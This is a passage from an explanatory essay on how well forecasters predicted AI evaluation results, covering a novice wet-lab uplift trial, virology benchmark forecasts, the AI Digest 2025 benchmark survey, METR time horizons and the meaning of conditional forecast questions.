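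| Number of bins | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.9% | 40% |
| 3 | 12% | 236% |
| 2 | 31% | 562% |

Superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their original scores were so good. If a superforecaster says 2% and the event doesn't happen, rounding to 7% makes her score about 13 times worse, but the difference is only 0.005. Still, rounding made superforecasters less accurate in all seven parts of the scale, including the middle. Among all forecasters, it slightly improved the typical score for the most extreme forecasts, probably because some people were overconfident.

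There are good reasons to think some of this applies to AI evaluations with no past results. The tournament's sponsor didn't pick questions to suit statistical models, and the benefit of precision didn't depend much on the region or topic. But people made these forecasts an average of only 76 days before the questions closed, and no question ran for several years. The study also didn't include a test that nobody had run.

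Whether precise probabilities improve a forecast depends on how much of the difference between them is real. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to some events and a 60% chance to an equal number of others, and someone rounds all of them to 50%. Rounding worsens her average Brier score by 0.01 if the events happen 40% and 60% of the time, but improves it by 0.004 if they happen 47% and 53% of the time. Her original forecasts score better only if the actual difference between the two groups is more than half the difference she forecast. Even if the full difference is real, she would need nearly 400 independent questions to clearly distinguish the benefit from luck.

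Nobody has that many resolved questions about brand-new evaluations. A forecaster can probably tell a test that current models will almost certainly fail from one they have a fair chance of passing, and rounding both to 50% would lose that information. The study gives her much less reason to insist on 42% rather than 45%, since even superforecasters could reliably use only about 11 bins on average, each roughly 9 percentage points wide.

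The study doesn't show that ranges are harmful, because it replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its bin, whereas a forecaster who says "30%, with a range of 15% to 50%" keeps her exact number. Friedman and colleagues justify using the midpoint by treating every probability in a bin as equally likely, which is the principle of indifference again.

Vague words are worse than either a number or a range. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good.

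### What a forecaster can report

Lyon (2017) combines a range with a best guess, so a forecaster doesn't have to choose between them. The forecaster can also say which new evidence would change the forecast most.

For the laboratory benchmark, the earlier calculation gave weights of 25%, 50% and 25% to an easy, medium and hard test, which led to a 45% chance that the model could reach 60%. With weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, the chance is 66%, and with weights of 10%, 40% and 50%, it is 26%. If there is also a 40% chance that the developer will publish the result in time, whatever the score, the forecast for the website's question is 18%, with a range of 10% to 26%.

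| New evidence | Forecast |
|---|---|
| A pilot rules out an easy test | 11% |
| A pilot rules out a hard test | 24% |
| The developer makes a binding promise to publish in time | 45% |
| The developer rules out publishing in time | 0% |

People would argue mostly about how difficult this benchmark is, but news about publication would change the forecast more than the pilot would. The range of 10% to 26% also leaves out uncertainty about the 40% chance of publication, and the forecaster should say so. When the question resolves, the website can give the 18% forecast a Brier score, and she can check whether the evidence she listed was the evidence that mattered.

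## How forecasts did when the evaluation had never been run

Researchers have checked two sets of forecasts about biology evaluations that had no published results. One evaluation was a trial of whether language models help novices in a laboratory, and forecasters expected the models to help far more than they did. The other was a written test that compared AI systems with expert virologists. The median forecaster predicted that AI would match the best team at least four years later than it did.

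### A trial with 153 novices

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site gave practical biology tasks to 153 people with very little laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*; Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block some questions about biology.

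The main measure was the share of people who completed three core tasks: keeping human cells growing, joining pieces of DNA into two plasmids (small rings of DNA), and using cells to produce a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, but received no protocols and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

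Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three tasks (6.6%), as did four of the 77 who also had language models (5.2%). With so few successes, the trial's estimate of the effect is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

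Other measures favoured the language models. More people in the language-model group succeeded at cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled all five of the trial's tasks, including two outside the core, estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, with an 85.5% probability that language models helped at all. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the main result, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. Language models probably helped these novices a little, but the correct answer to a forecasting question about the three core tasks was still 5.2%.

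### How far off the forecasts were

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict both success rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these medians:

| | Number of people | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
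| Biosecurity experts | 30 | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups | |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The miss for the language-model group was too large to be explained by chance. If the true success rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about four in a thousand. The forecast for the internet-only group was much closer. With a true rate of 12%, the chance of five or fewer successes among 76 people would have been about 9%.

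The trial's designers were also too optimistic. To decide how many people to recruit, they forecast what share of participants would complete all three steps. For the internet-only group, they assumed success rates of 53% for cell culture, 58.5% for assembling DNA and 42% for producing the virus, which multiply to 13%. They also assumed that people who were good at cell culture would tend to be good at producing the virus, with a correlation of 0.4, which raised the forecast to 18.8%. They expected 40.4% for the language-model group.

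Their assumption for cell culture was nearly right, since 55.3% of the internet-only group succeeded. Most of the error came from the other two tasks, which were much harder for novices than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. After the trial, but before they knew who was in which group, the researchers lowered the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth of its original level. The forecasts would probably have been no more accurate under the original threshold.

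### Did superforecasters do better?

Superforecasters' medians were the closest to the result in both conditions, and virologists' were the furthest away. However, the groups were small and people within them disagreed widely. Parry and colleagues compared the groups with t-tests:

| Comparison | Condition | Medians | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists and everyone else | Internet only | 30% and 10% | 0.179 |
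| Virologists and everyone else | With language models | 40% and 20% | 0.065 |
| Superforecasters and all experts | Internet only | 8.2% and 20% | 0.727 |
| Superforecasters and all experts | With language models | 16.2% and 40% | 0.239 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ. None of the four p-values is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. However, a t-test compares means, so a few very high answers can hide a real difference between medians.

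Parry and colleagues also used a bootstrap, repeatedly resampling the forecasters at random and recalculating the medians. In more than 75% of these samples, superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. That supports the order in the table, but there is a fair chance that other forecasters from the same groups would have produced a different order.

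The virologists did worse when the institute ranked all 77 people by their accuracy on 12 questions with known answers. The top 15 consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If everyone had been equally skilled, the chance of no virologist making the top 15 would have been about 1.5%. The institute tried other cut-offs before it settled on 15, so this figure probably makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

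Even a clear win on this trial would not show that superforecasters are better at predicting trials in general, because they gave low forecasts and the result was low. If the results had matched the designers' planned 18.8% and 40.4%, the virologists' forecast of 40% for the language-model group would have been almost exactly right, and the superforecasters' 16% would have been far too low.

The two groups also made different mistakes. The virologists' main mistake was about what novices can do without AI. They overestimated the internet-only group's success by a factor of more than four, whereas superforecasters were nearly right about it. The virologists' medians imply that language models would raise the success rate by a third, and the superforecasters' medians imply that they would double it. For the three core tasks, the pooled analysis estimated a ratio of 1.32, with a 95% interval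 from 0.69 to 2.35. Both groups' answers fall within that interval, so the result doesn't show which group better predicted how much AI would help.

There is little evidence from elsewhere. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) looks for earlier comparisons between generalists and specialists on long-range questions and finds very few. In one, people predicted the effects of economic development programmes after two to nine years, and superforecasters' ranges contained the true effect more often than academics' ranges did. The paper concludes that the "scant evidence" leans towards superforecasters.

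### Forecasts for a repeat of the trial

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered a second one, knowing the trial's results. They had to imagine the same trial with newer models but the same tasks and number of participants. Their median forecast for the language-model group was 7% if the trial took place in 2026 and 11% if it took place in 2030. The middle half of the answers ran from 6% to 7.5% for 2026 and from 8% to 15% for 2030.

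These forecasters had gone from having no past result to having one, and they stayed very close to it. To see how close, suppose a forecaster had expected 27% and treated that belief as if it were data on seven extra participants. Adding it to the trial's four successes among 77 people gives

(0.27 × 7 + 4)/(7 + 77) = 7%

This calculation allows for no improvement in the models. So a forecaster who moved from 27% to 7% either gave her earlier view almost no weight or expected very little AI progress over a year. Either could be reasonable, but four successes are also consistent with a true rate of 12%, so sticking this closely to one noisy result could be another mistake.

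There is already some reason to think that 7% is too low. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. Better advice might not produce many more successes, but it removes one of the obstacles that kept the 2025 figure down.

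Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* presents the trial as a baseline for later ones, but nobody appears to have published a repeat yet. A single repeat of the same size might not settle much. If the true success rate were 7%, a group of 77 would have between two and nine successes (3% to 12%) about 93% of the time. That range includes the forecasts for both 2026 and 2030. A repeat in which a third of the group succeeded would show that 7% was far too low, but a repeat of this size could not reliably distinguish 7% from 11%.

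### When would AI match the best virologists?

SecureBio, another non-profit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions are about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment and how to fix it, so it is similar to the imaginary laboratory benchmark. Before anyone had published a result, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about how AI might change the risk of an epidemic. One question was when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the test.

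*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent to a survey run from December 2024 to February 2025 expected an AI model to match a group of top virologists after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

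Respondents had very little information to base their forecasts on. TIME reported that they did not know SecureBio was already running AI systems on the test, and SecureBio released its results only in April. The institute also did not measure the human teams until after the survey, so respondents had to guess both the score AI would need to beat and how quickly AI would improve. If they had expected the best team to get nearly everything right, a date after 2030 would have been more reasonable.

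o3 may not have met the exact terms of the question, which asked when AI would "outperform" the best team. The institute says that o3 could "match" a group of top virologists. Scores in other reports raise the same doubt. Individual experts averaged 22% on the parts of the test they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on the questions without images, which suggests a score in the 40s. But the newspaper reports that the best human teams do about as well as the latest models, which score 55% to 61%. These figures come from different sets of questions, so they do not show that the institute was wrong. Even if AI did not match the best teams until those later models, it did so by 2026, more than four years before the median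 forecast.

A median date alone does not show how surprising an early result should be. Suppose a respondent thought AI had the same chance each month of passing the best team, and a 50% chance of doing so within six years. She would then have thought there was about a 4% chance of it happening in the first four months (1 − 0.5^(4/72)), or less if she expected progress to start slowly and speed up. A result that early should make her doubt the view of AI progress behind her forecast, although one unlikely event does not prove her wrong.

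Superforecasters had no visible advantage over experts. The institute reports that both groups expected such abilities to take until about 2030. It also thinks AI had probably reached a second such ability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, soon after the survey. The two forecasting errors are not independent, because both involve the same o3-era models.

### Why the errors went in opposite directions

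Forecasters of the laboratory trial also overestimated how many people would succeed with only the internet, so part of their error had nothing to do with AI. Hong and colleagues cite a study of 100 social science projects in which forecasters, on average, overestimated the effects. When a trial has no past results, forecasters can still use the errors in forecasts of other trials as a base rate. A forecaster who expected language models to double the success rate could have used those errors to move her estimate closer to no effect.

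An obvious explanation for the rest is that one evaluation was a written test and the other required manual work. An AI can explain how to keep cells alive without being able to show a novice what doing it properly looks and feels like. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation.

The AI system also answers the written test alone, whereas a novice in the laboratory had to ask it the right questions and recognise a bad reply. Scores on the virology test suggest that this difference matters a great deal even without manual work. Novices with help from language models scored 28%, Hindustan Times reported, about half of what the latest models score alone. Some of that gap may be because the novices used older models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern across several written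 biology tests. Novices gained substantially from language models and beat experts on some tests, but models working alone often did better still.

The conversations from the laboratory trial suggest a third difference, in the knowledge each evaluation required. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, particularly for assembling plasmids, so the novices' lack of manual skill was not the only problem. METR (2026) notes that o3 had beaten 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, but choosing the right pieces of DNA is a different skill from working out why an experiment failed. A written test of choosing DNA might have given forecasters a much better idea of how the trial would go.

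The data therefore show that wrong advice and the difficulty of using a model both played a part, but not how much each contributed or how much was due to manual skill. To find out, researchers could compare novices who have correct written instructions with novices who rely on a language model. If those with correct instructions also failed, manual skill would be the main barrier.

How each question resolves could also help explain why the errors differed. The question about matching virologists resolves as soon as any one model does so, while the trial depended on how a group of people did with the models available in a single summer. Each additional model is another chance to beat the best team, although it adds less when models improve together. This is unlikely to explain the whole error, because the best model would have to be more than four years ahead of the typical one forecasters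 had in mind. Such a lead is hard to believe because Justen found that the top score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled among models released between November 2022 and April 2025.

Such rapid progress makes it more plausible that respondents had an outdated idea of what AI could do. Someone whose impressions came from the models of early 2023 would have started from a much lower score. But this can't explain the forecasts of the trial, because people who underestimate AI should predict too little help from it, and these forecasters predicted too much. SecureBio's results had been public for months by the time of the trial survey, so some forecasters may have heard that AI was beating virologists and assumed that novices would benefit just as much. The published answers don't show whether they did.

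The answers about the virology test also don't show whether respondents misjudged AI's current score or its rate of progress. Someone who thinks AI scores 5% today and is improving quickly can give the same date as someone who thinks it scores 20% and is improving slowly. The institute could have distinguished between them by first asking what the best existing model would score.

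## How forecasts did when some scores already existed

In November 2024, the website AI Digest opened a survey that asked what the best AI score on each of five benchmarks would be by the end of 2025. Unlike the two biology evaluations, each benchmark already had at least one published AI score. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score at the time was 2%.

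### The AI Digest survey

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The organisers gave respondents the best score they knew of on each benchmark. Epoch AI later compared the forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
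| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points. Someone who expected no change from the starting scores would have missed by 40.

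Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. About three-quarters said they had worked on or studied AI, but most of those had done so for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These respondents were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected such machines later, which is some evidence against the possibility that the group did well just because progress was fast in 2025.

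Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The share of ranges that contained it ran from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. The average over the five benchmarks was 81%, almost exactly the 80% expected. But all the ranges for a benchmark were checked against the same result, so the hundreds of ranges were tested on only five outcomes.

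Two of the results are also less certain than they look. The RE-Bench question covered seven tasks, but the score of 1.13 comes from five of them. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so respondents were forecasting a somewhat different test. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error.

### FrontierMath before and after o3

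While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24% on FrontierMath. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters before the announcement and 275 after it. The earlier group's median forecast was about 30 points below the final result, and the later group's was about 10 points above it. If the survey had closed in mid-December, its FrontierMath forecast would have been its least accurate. The overall median of 40% was very close to the result because the two groups' errors offset each other.

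A starting score of 2% therefore helped forecasters very little, and a second score seems to have helped a lot. But different people answered before and after the announcement, and the later group had also seen how much a new kind of model could improve on many tests at once.

The second score was also not quite comparable with the result, because OpenAI measured the 24% and Epoch AI measured the 40.7%. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7%, so on its measure the best score rose by 22 points. A respondent who predicted that rise exactly and added it to OpenAI's figure would have forecast 46%.

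### Starting from the wrong score

The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. The organisers had given the best existing score as 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The median forecast was 27 points above the organisers' figure. Adding the same 27 points to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

There is some evidence that people forecast by adjusting the number they are given. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, reviewed her answers on her blog Planned Obsolescence and concluded that she had predicted AI companies' revenue by multiplying the survey's starting figure by a growth factor. That figure, $4.7 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, was out of date, and Epoch AI thinks about $6.4 billion was more accurate. The median forecast for the end of 2025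 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Respondents also underestimated growth, since multiplying $6.4 billion by the median forecast's growth factor of 3.4 gives only $22 billion.

A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Epoch AI found that some called the tasks hard without extrapolating from past scores. Others expected developers to withhold high scores, because a model that does well on a cybersecurity test might also help attackers and attract scrutiny. But Anthropic ran 39 of the tasks and reported that its Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32. These respondents may have been right about the incentive but gave it too much weight.

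For SWE-bench Verified, some respondents started from a score that was too high. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3, but Binksmith and colleagues excluded this score, saying that o3 had five attempts at each problem and their question allowed only one. The best score that counted was 62% in December 2024. Respondents who started from 72% argued that scores rise quickly in the middle of the S-shaped curve and predicted about 90%.

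*AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, made a similar mistake. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, it started from 72% and predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%. But the wrong starting score can't fully explain the survey's error, because other respondents started from 55% and the median was still too high.

### OpenAI's risk levels

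The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would report a higher risk level for its models in four areas. OpenAI rated the risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical, so respondents had a current level but no series of numbers to extend.

| Question | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity rises from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
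| Model autonomy rises from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion rises from medium to high | 40% | None, as OpenAI dropped the category | |

The three scores average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Without the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, the average would be 0.14, which is better than 0.25. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave that question unresolved, because OpenAI had replaced its framework and now tracked the risk differently. They later counted it as a "yes".

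A model could meet OpenAI's definition of high risk in this area by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, or by giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating a threat. Many respondents argued that new kinds of threat were unlikely, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They also doubted that models would help people with basic training, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 reached that level. The question resolved "yes" based on what OpenAI reported, so the result doesn't conflict with the laboratory trial in which language models made little difference to novices.

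These forecasts look worse than the ones about benchmarks, but we can't say by how much, because giving a 60% probability to something that happened and missing a score by 10 points are errors on different scales.

### The trend model and the crowd

In February 2025, a month after the survey closed, Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts from models' release dates, which covered three of the same benchmarks. The table compares the two sets of forecasts, using the best public test set-ups where the trend model had data on them:

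| Benchmark | Trend model | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Both forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, and both forecasts for Cybench were too low. Averaging the two methods would still have left errors of about 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 18 points on Cybench. The methods differ, but they relied on many of the same public scores, so their errors were not independent. The close agreement between the SWE-bench Verified forecasts might therefore have made a reader too confident in them.

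Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for the simple and best public set-ups were much closer together on Cybench than on SWE-bench Verified. They thought this was probably because developers had put far less effort into getting good results on Cybench. If so, developers could still raise their scores by improving the set-up. A trend fitted to past scores would not include that improvement, which may explain the error on Cybench.

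The crowd did much better than the trend model on RE-Bench. The trend model was based on few results from METR, which had not tried hard to get the best performance from the AI models. The survey's starting score of 0.60 already came from an intensive set-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, had 128 attempts at each task, and only the best counted. Respondents could also allow for new reasoning models, which the trend model left out.

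The trend model's 95% interval was more useful than its median forecast. The best RE-Bench score passed 1 by the end of 2025, a year before the median date but within the interval.

Three or four people on Metaculus also answered each of the survey's questions about Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. Their forecasts were 62% for Cybench, the same as the survey's, and 77% for SWE-bench Verified, which was slightly too low. With so few forecasters, this shows little except that not everyone overestimated SWE-bench Verified.

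### Forecasts from 2022

An older tournament shows what happened when people forecast further ahead. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 superforecasters and specialists. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

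| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasts for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY had large errors even though all three had published AI scores in 2022. Participants had to predict several years of progress, and a small error in the yearly rate compounds. Suppose the time it takes AI to do something falls by half every year, but a forecaster expects it to fall by a third. Her estimate is 1.3 times too long after one year and 2.4 times too long after three.

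The four results were not independent, so multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for them, which gives about 3 in 100,000, understates the chance of all four happening. That chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. The superforecasters were clearly too pessimistic about AI progress, but this was mostly one mistake that affected all four questions.

The specialists did better on these questions, where the superforecasters' lower forecasts hurt their accuracy. In the laboratory trial, giving lower forecasts had helped the superforecasters come closest. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

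Individual participants did no better overall than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but still not clearly better than continuing the trend. Many of the 38 questions were about rare events or things that change slowly, so predicting no change worked well, but it would have worked very badly for the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey.

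### The expert panel's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (*Introducing LEAP*). In late 2025 it asked participants to predict the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

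The 2030 forecast was badly wrong, since a model reached it within weeks, but the test was very small. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three.

A model that can solve 14% of such problems on average has about a 5% chance of solving at least five out of 15. If ten such models took the test and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would solve five or more would be 39%. One lucky result is enough to raise the best score, so someone forecasting the best score on a small test should predict a higher score than she expects from a typical leading model.

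In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about METR's time horizon for an 80% chance of success, which METR reports alongside the 50% version in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

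On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That was already above the public's median forecast. The record would have to rise another 10% by the end of the year to match the experts' forecast.

The experts' median forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months, close to the average rate from 2019 to 2025. Using the more recent rate, a doubling every four months, would have given a forecast of 6.4 hours. Even with plenty of past results, the experts had to decide how many years of them to use.

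The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Starting from the Mythos result, the horizon would reach eight hours in about October 2026 if it doubled every four months, and in early 2027 if it doubled every seven months.

METR has since changed the test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented new results on models' ability to help with AI research. The update added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, so the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 will probably be too low. But a horizon measured on the new tasks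 may not be comparable with the 1.5 hours that panellists started from.

Even on the old tasks, the results depended on the choice of statistical method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A change of that size in the 80% horizon would be larger than the difference between the public's and the superforecasters' forecasts.

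Cotra had similar trouble forecasting the 50% horizon. On 14 January 2026, when the record was just under five hours, she predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

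The new estimate had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate alone was weak evidence for such a large revision. Cotra relied more on the tasks themselves. METR had only 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once, so the test was nearly saturated.

### How much a starting score is worth

A forecaster can use the S-shaped curve to turn a single score into a forecast. In January 2026, Cotra put the recent growth of Epoch AI's index at 15.5 points a year. With a slope of 0.15, the value used earlier for the laboratory benchmark, a year of progress adds 0.15 × 15.5 = 2.3 to the logit of each score. Applying this to the survey's starting scores gives:

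| Benchmark | Starting score | Calculated score | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 93% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 85% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 77% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 17% | 40% | 40.7% |

The calculated scores miss by an average of 10 points, about the same as the survey's median forecasts. The comparison is unfair to the respondents, because the calculation uses a growth rate from after the end of 2025, which they had to guess. Still, on Cybench and OSWorld, one score and a good estimate of the pace of progress would have been enough for a fairly accurate forecast.

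Existing scores would not have been enough for an accurate forecast on FrontierMath. Starting from o3's 24% instead of 2%, the calculation gives 76%, which is even further from the result. The likely reason is that FrontierMath has a gentler slope, because its problems range from undergraduate to research level. A forecaster can't estimate a slope from one score. The Epoch AI analyst who wrote up the survey had also thought 75% was a reasonable forecast, because about three-quarters of the problems were below research level.

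The errors in AI Digest's survey seem small next to those for the biology evaluations, but the surveys differed in more than whether scores already existed. The laboratory trial depended on what novices did with AI, and the virology question was about a date that most respondents thought was years away. The biology surveys' respondents were biologists and professional forecasters, while AI Digest's were mostly AI enthusiasts.

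The five benchmarks also provide less evidence than five independent tests would, because their scores tend to rise together and respondents who gave a high forecast for one tended to give high forecasts for the rest. Researchers could measure the value of a first score directly by asking people to forecast results on one new benchmark and showing its first score to a random half of the forecasters.

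## Asking what would follow if a model reached a given score

A developer that learns its model will probably score 80% on a biology test still has to decide how to respond, which depends on how much harm such a model could cause. Researchers therefore ask conditional questions, such as how likely an epidemic would be if a model matched the best virologists, sometimes years before any model does. Critics doubt that the answers are usable, because they can usually never be checked against what happens.

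### What "if" means

Call the supposed test result A and the outcome B. The probability of B given A, written P(B|A), has a standard definition, which Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, take as their starting point:

P(B|A) = P(A and B)/P(A)

The probability of an outcome given a score is defined only if the probability of that score is above zero. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model will score 90% on the laboratory benchmark, and a 12% chance that it will score 90% and the developer will then restrict access to it. The chance of restricted access given the score is 12/20, or 60%. This number doesn't depend on what the developer would do after a lower score.

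P(B|A) is the probability someone should assign to B on learning that A has happened, which can differ from the probability of B if somebody makes A happen. For example, a developer could get a score of 90% by training its model on the benchmark's answers, which would not make the model any better at biology. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight jokes that investors would expect the blog's readers to be unusually charming and good-looking, even though reading it doesn't improve anyone's looks.

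Philosophers distinguish between indicative and subjunctive supposition, and *Four Approaches to Supposition*, by Eva, Shear and Fitelson, compares the two. In a well-known example, "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is clearly true, because Kennedy was shot, but "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is probably false. A survey question that begins "if a model matched the best virologists" could be read as either kind of supposition.

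The difference can be large when A and B have a common cause. In this invented example, the score has no effect on whether anyone misuses AI, but both depend on how fast the whole field is moving:

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that the model scores 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of serious misuse, whatever the score | 2% | 0.5% |

A high score has a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%, and fast progress accounts for 24 of those 31 percentage points. The chance of misuse is therefore about 1.7% given a high score and about 0.6% given a lower one. Someone who read these numbers as the effect of the model would conclude that it almost triples the risk, even though the model adds none.

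A model that scores as well as the best virologists might help somebody make a virus. Its score would also be a sign that rival models are nearly as good and that better ones are coming, or it might alarm the developer into adding safeguards. An official deciding how worried to be should consider all of this, while a developer deciding whether to release the model needs to consider only what the release would cause.

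Choosing at random whether A happens separates the two, because A then can't be a sign of anything else. Researchers did this in the eight-week wet-lab trial by randomly assigning the 153 novices to have access to language models or not. But nobody can randomly assign how capable the next model will be.

### When the question is void

If the condition is never met, a conditional question is void and forecasters get no score for it. Conditional prediction markets return traders' money in that case. In an example from *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a trader pays $0.12 for a contract and gets the $0.12 back if the condition isn't met. If it is met, the contract pays $1 if the outcome occurs and nothing otherwise.

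This weakens the incentive to answer carefully. With the Brier score, someone who believes *q* but reports *p* should expect to lose (*p* − *q*)² on an ordinary question. On a conditional question, she should expect to lose only

P(A) × (*p* − *q*)²

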